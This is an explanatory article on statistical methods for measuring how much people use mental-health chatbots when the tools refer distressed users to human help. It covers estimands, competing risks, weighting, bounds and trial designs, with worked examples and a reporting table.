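A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. The standard guide to defining one is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) from ICH, an international council that sets common technical rules for medicines. ICH wrote it mainly for drug trials but says the principles also apply to observational studies.

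Researchers who follow the ICH guideline decide in advance how to treat "intercurrent events", which happen after treatment starts and affect what later measurements mean or whether they exist. A referral is such an event, because an employee's later use of the chatbot may depend on what help she found elsewhere. ICH distinguishes these events from missing data. Her later sessions are missing data if she returns to the app but the vendor has deleted her records, but not if she never opens it again, because then there are no sessions to record.

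The guideline has five strategies for intercurrent events. The table applies them to referral.

| Strategy | Question about engagement | Answer in the 1,000-user example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How much do people use a chatbot that refers some of them? | 9.6 sessions |
| While on treatment | How much do people use it before any referral? | 9.6 sessions |
| Hypothetical | How much would people use it if it referred nobody? | 10.5 sessions, if the assumed 20 sessions per distressed user is right |
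| Principal stratum | How much do people use it if they are not the kind of user it refers? | 10 sessions |
| Composite | What share of people either keep using it or reach human help? | Unknown without data on who reached help |

The top two answers match only because no referred user in the example came back.

An employer should usually choose the treatment policy strategy. It is paying for a chatbot that makes referrals, so it needs to know how much staff use that chatbot. The analyst also doesn't have to guess what referred users would have done without the referral. ICH suggests adding a figure for the event, in this case referral, so the employer would read "9.6 sessions per user, with 5% of users referred".

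A composite outcome suits a safety team, which cares more about whether people in danger reached someone, but the team should also report the outcome's parts separately. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* (Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical trials of online programmes with the same 15% failure rate. In one, nearly all the failures are people whose suicidal thoughts did not ease, and in the other, nearly all are people who went to hospital. A chatbot could similarly get a good composite score because many distressed users kept chatting, even if few of them reached a counsellor. The team also shouldn't count a referral as a failure, since that would penalise the chatbot for making one.

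A clinician considering the chatbot for a patient might want to know how much similar patients use it before a referral, and how soon referrals usually happen. This calls for the while-on-treatment strategy, which stops at the referral. That makes it a poor guide to how patients fare, because it misses any harm soon afterwards. For symptoms, the clinician needs results for everyone, including those who left. Heinrich and colleagues discuss a close parallel, in which some users of an online depression programme become suicidal and need hospital treatment. Following everyone gives a clinically relevant result, but it combines the effects of the programme and the hospital treatment.

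The hypothetical strategy suits a researcher who wants to know whether distress itself makes people lose interest. Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024), in *The estimands framework*, advise researchers to specify how the event, here a referral, would have been avoided. "No referral" could mean that the chatbot ignored a suicidal disclosure, that the user never became suicidal, or that a counsellor was already in the chat. Each would probably lead to a different number of sessions.

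Researchers can also estimate a hypothetical estimand by accident. Kahan and colleagues explain that if an analyst sets all data after the event to missing, some common statistical models in effect fill in what would have happened without the event. An engagement study that stops observing users at referral may therefore estimate how much people would use the product if no one were referred, while readers assume the figure describes actual use.

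The principal stratum strategy is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows at sign-up whom the chatbot will refer. It is also hard to use when comparing two versions of a chatbot. A version with a lower referral threshold refers more people, so its remaining users are less distressed on average. A study that dropped the referred users from both versions would therefore compare different kinds of people.

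### Reporting each exit separately

An employee may stop using a chatbot because it bores her or because a referral led her to a counsellor. Most engagement studies count both the same way, as Sinha and colleagues did with Wysa. Their study also excluded patients planning to start in-person mental health treatment, who might have been especially likely to leave for human care. In an app study of psychiatric outpatients, 11.8% gave "Use of face-to-face offerings" as a reason for dropping out, according to *Reasons for non-participation and dropout in a longitudinal study*.

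Competing-risks analysis treats these as separate exits and reports the cumulative incidence of each. This is the probability that a user has left by that exit by a given date, without having left by another one first. Suppose 100 severely distressed people start using a chatbot:

| | Left after a referral | Left from boredom | Still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| During week 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| During week 2 | 6 | 30 | 24 |
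| Cumulative incidence after two weeks | 26% | 50% | 24% |
| Kaplan–Meier estimate | 28% | 60% | |

The cumulative incidences and the share still active add up to 100%. The last row gives the estimates from the Kaplan–Meier method, the usual one for censored data, when the analyst treats the other type of exit as censoring. In the first week, 20% of users leave from boredom, and half of the 60 people remaining do so in the second week. The method applies that half to everyone who had not left from boredom in the first week, including the 20 who had left after a referral, so its estimate for boredom is 20% plus half of 80%, or 60%. Adding the 28% for referral and the 24% still active gives an impossible total of 112%.

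This happens with real data too. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* (Kim, 2024) describes 81 patients who had a stem cell transplant after intensive preparatory treatment. The Kaplan–Meier method gave three-year estimates of 58% for death from the treatment and 50% for relapse. These add up to more than 100%, although no patient could have both as a first event and some were alive and free of disease. The competing-risks method gave 50% for death from the treatment and 30% for relapse.

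*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that analysts have read the Kaplan–Meier figure as describing "an ideal world where the other types of events do not exist". For a chatbot, that is a world without referrals, so read this way, the figure estimates the hypothetical estimand. When a tool refers only 5% of its users, the two methods will give almost the same rate of boredom for the whole user base, but they can differ a lot for severely distressed users.

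Many people keep using a chatbot after a safety alert, so a referral alone doesn't mean that a user has left. The analyst needs a rule for identifying exits, such as counting users as gone after 28 days without a session and recording whether the chatbot referred them in their last week of use. The accurate label for those who were referred that week is "left within a week of a referral", since some may have left for other reasons, such as boredom.

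Repeating the analysis with other definitions of leaving is also worthwhile. *Defining and reporting treatment dropout in blended therapy for mental health* compared five definitions of dropout in treatment that combined a therapist with digital sessions. Under two of them, people who dropped out had more depression and anxiety than those who stayed, but the differences were not statistically significant under the other three.

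### Weighting the people who remain

Cumulative incidence describes how people left, but not how much they would have used the chatbot without a referral. For that, researchers can try inverse probability weighting, in which users who remain stand in for similar users who left. It has four steps:

1. Stop counting each user's sessions when the chatbot refers her.
2. Use what was known beforehand, such as questionnaire scores and past use, to estimate each user's probability of remaining unreferred.
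3. Give each user who remains a weight of one divided by that probability.
4. Calculate the average with those weights.

Suppose a chatbot has 900 users with little distress, who average eight sessions and whom it never refers. It also has 100 moderately distressed users and refers 50 of them. The other 50 average 18 sessions. If the analyst drops the referred users, the average for the remaining 950 is 8.5. With weighting, each of the 50 remaining moderately distressed users gets a weight of two, because each had a one-half probability of not being referred. The average rises to 9.0, which is correct if the referred users would have behaved like the others in their group.

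When referrals can happen at any time, the analyst multiplies together a person's probabilities of remaining unreferred in each period. Someone with a 90% chance of remaining unreferred each week has a 73% chance of remaining so for three weeks, so their weight is 1/0.73, or about 1.37. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* (Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues, 2025) recommends including factors that change over time, because these often help to determine who leaves. For a chatbot, that would mean including the latest distress score as well as the one at sign-up.

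The method assumes that the analyst has recorded everything that affects both referral and later use, which nobody can test. This assumption is most plausible when chance plays a large part in who gets a referral, for example because a language model's replies vary. But if some users avoided a referral by hiding their distress, the analyst would be using them to stand in for users who were open about theirs.

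Weighting still tends to be better than dropping people at the event. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* (Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in simulated trials. Weighting did better in most scenarios, even when the researchers deliberately left out some relevant factors. The exception was an unusual case where two biases in the unweighted analysis cancelled out.

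Researchers can weight for unanswered follow-up questionnaires in the same way, but very heavy dropout makes the results unreliable. In a study of the mental health chatbot Clare, only 21 people finished, and the 348 who did not were more distressed at the start, according to *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*. Each person who finished would have to represent nearly 18 people on average, so one unusual answer could change the result considerably.

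### Why weighting fails above a threshold

Many tools refer everyone above a threshold. Those users have no chance of remaining unreferred, so their weight would be one divided by zero. In the 1,000-user example, the chatbot refers all 50 severely distressed people. The remaining 950 include nobody like them, so weighting them cannot show how often a severely distressed person would have come back.

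Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish gaps in the data that arise by chance from those that arise by rule. A larger sample would probably fill the gap if the tool sometimes leaves severely distressed users unreferred and the study happened to include none of them, but not if the rule is to refer them all.

Statistical software may not reveal the problem. Zivich and colleagues give an example where nobody with one combination of characteristics is in one of the two groups being compared. Logistic regression, a common statistical model, never estimates a probability of exactly zero, so it still produces weights by extrapolating from other people. A more flexible machine-learning method gave similar estimates with one setting, but with another it estimated a probability of zero, which made the calculation impossible. An analyst should therefore count the unreferred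 users at each level of distress before weighting anything.

If the chatbot referred every user above the threshold, the analyst can limit the claim to users below it, choose an estimand that doesn't depend on what would have happened without referrals, or calculate bounds instead of a single figure.

### Bounds for the 1,000-user example

Suppose each of the 50 referred users would have had between 2 and 40 sessions if the chatbot had not referred them. The lower limit is 2 because each had already had 2. The other 950 users had 9,500 sessions in total.

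- Lowest possible average: (9,500 + 50 × 2) ÷ 1,000 = 9.6
- Highest possible average: (9,500 + 50 × 40) ÷ 1,000 = 11.5

The overall average without referrals is therefore between 9.6 and 11.5 sessions. This range is 1.9 sessions wide, which is the share of users referred multiplied by the uncertainty about each of them (0.05 × 38). That is precise enough for most purposes. But severely distressed users could have averaged anything from 8 fewer sessions than everyone else to 30 more, so we can't tell from the bounds whether distress increases or reduces use.

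The range also widens quickly as referrals become more common. If a chatbot referred 26.5% of its users, which was the alert rate in the second phase of the Sona study, the same limits would give a range about ten sessions wide.

The upper limit of 40 is a judgement. The analyst should choose it before seeing the results, perhaps based on how much the heaviest users use the app, and report how other limits would change the range. A limit of 20 would lower the top of the range to 10.5, and a limit of 60 would raise it to 12.5. These bounds cover only the uncertainty about the referred users, so a study of a sample also has to allow for sampling error.

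### Randomising the form of help

Researchers can safely randomise the wording or form of the help that suicidal users get, as long as everyone gets some. Withholding referrals from a random half would answer the question directly, but people could die as a result. Instead, every user the tool flags could immediately see a button for a crisis line, and a random half could also be offered a call from a counsellor. The Koko trial was similar, since both versions of the app listed crisis services.

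Such a trial shows whether one form of help leads to more contact with services, or more later use of the chatbot, than another. It can't show the effect of a referral compared with none.

The tool should assign users to groups at their first referral, not at sign-up. Otherwise, people in the group offered calls might learn that disclosing distress leads to an offer, and some might hide it. The people referred in the two groups would then differ before the comparison began. The analysis should include everyone assigned, even those who closed the app at once. Researchers also have to measure contact the same way in both groups, because a version that keeps asking "did you get through?" will record more contacts even if no more people call.

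The main obstacle is that too few users are referred. By the usual standards, a trial needs about 290 referred users in each of two groups to detect a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who contact a service. If a chatbot refers 5% of its users, the trial would need about 11,600 users in total. Few employers have that many, so a vendor would have to run the trial across several companies.

### Comparing users near a threshold

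In their phone survey of recent hospital patients, Bentley and colleagues looked for an effect of their calls by examining answers near the threshold. An operator can similarly compare later use of the tool by people just above and just below a threshold. To keep this safe, the tool should show the crisis line to people on both sides and use the threshold only to decide who gets something extra, such as a counsellor's call.

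Some people below the threshold may get a call anyway, for instance by pressing an SOS button. Suppose 90% of users just above the threshold get a call, compared with 10% of those just below, and the users above have four fewer sessions over the next month. The difference in calls is 80 percentage points, so the estimated effect of a call is 4 ÷ 0.8, or five fewer sessions.

This estimate assumes that users can't manipulate their scores and that nothing else changes at the threshold. In the phone survey, some people lowered a high rating to just below the threshold, probably to avoid a call. A classifier score that users can't see is harder to manipulate, although they can still soften their wording. The design also needs a scale with many steps. It wouldn't work for the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts if any answer above "not at all" leads to a call, because people who answer "several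 days" are too different from those who answer "not at all".

Even a good comparison applies only to people near the threshold, so it reveals little about those in the most danger. A single employer may also have only a few users close enough to the threshold to compare.

### Following up by consent

Asking people is the most direct way to find out whether they left to get help. Heinrich and colleagues recommend considering follow-up outside the app, for example by phone, because people who stop using a programme also stop answering the questions inside it.

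A workplace tool could ask every user at sign-up for permission to contact her after four weeks through a personal email address or phone number. If researchers contacted only referred users, the message could reveal a crisis to anyone who saw it. Researchers could ask each user whether she contacted a service, whether anyone answered, and, if she stopped using the chatbot, why. The research team would hold the contact details separately from the employer.

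The estimate depends on the doubtful assumption that people who agree and reply resemble those who don't, so researchers should also report the lowest and highest the true rate could be, as with the unanswered questionnaires in the Sona study.

Anonymous tools can't follow every referred user. The UCSF Cope chatbot did not collect users' identities, so Jackson-Triche and colleagues could not track repeat use or ask users for feedback. A random code stored on the user's phone would let a tool count return visits without a name, but it would miss return visits from a new phone and would not show whether the user had found help.

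### Counting EAP clients

An employee assistance programme can report how many new clients it gets from a company without identifying any of them. If the number rises after the company introduces a chatbot, the chatbot may be sending people to counselling. The evidence is stronger if several sites introduce the chatbot at different times and the number rises after each launch.

This assumes that nothing else changed, such as redundancies or a poster campaign for the EAP, and that the EAP kept counting clients in the same way. Small numbers are again a problem. If an EAP normally gets 60 new clients a year from a company, chance alone could easily put the yearly count anywhere from 45 to 75, so if the chatbot sent ten more, the increase would prove little. The EAP could instead ask new clients how they heard about it and report only the yearly total who came through the chatbot. Some would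 forget or decline to answer, but the total would include only clients who said the chatbot had referred them.

Splitting small groups further makes the statistics less reliable and people easier to identify. Jackson-Triche and colleagues had a large user base, but few people followed each path through their chatbot. Only 75 people who already had a clinician were in the comparison of who wanted services. Combining data from several years or employers is usually better than reporting by department.

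### A table for every engagement study

Researchers can describe all this briefly, and should start by stating the estimand in one sentence, such as "average sessions in the first 28 days among everyone who opened the chatbot, including sessions after a referral". Standard reporting rules don't yet require this. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, part of the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, explains estimands, but the guideline's developers did not reach consensus on requiring them.

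A table should then show what happened to the users. It should count people rather than alerts, because one person can trigger many alerts, and it should cover the same period in every row. Figures that nobody collected should be marked "not recorded", since readers might take a blank for zero. The last column shows how much of the table UCSF Cope's published figures can fill. UCSF Cope's chart of where users left the chat adds detail about the early stages, but not about what happened afterwards.

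| Stage | What to report | UCSF Cope, April 2020 to May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | People whose answers or messages the tool checked for distress | Up to 3,785, with possible repeat users |
| Flagged | People above the threshold, separately for each trigger | 89 for immediate danger; 1,783 reported some form of distress |
| Referred | People given a service's details, with offers of a handoff listed separately | 89 referred to 911; 630 left details for a call from a navigator |
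| Connected | People who communicated with a human helper, and how the researchers know | Not reported |
| Returned | People who used the tool again within 30 days of an escalation | Not recorded, because the chatbot was anonymous |
| Excluded | People left out of the analysis, with the reason and the stage they had reached | Not reported |
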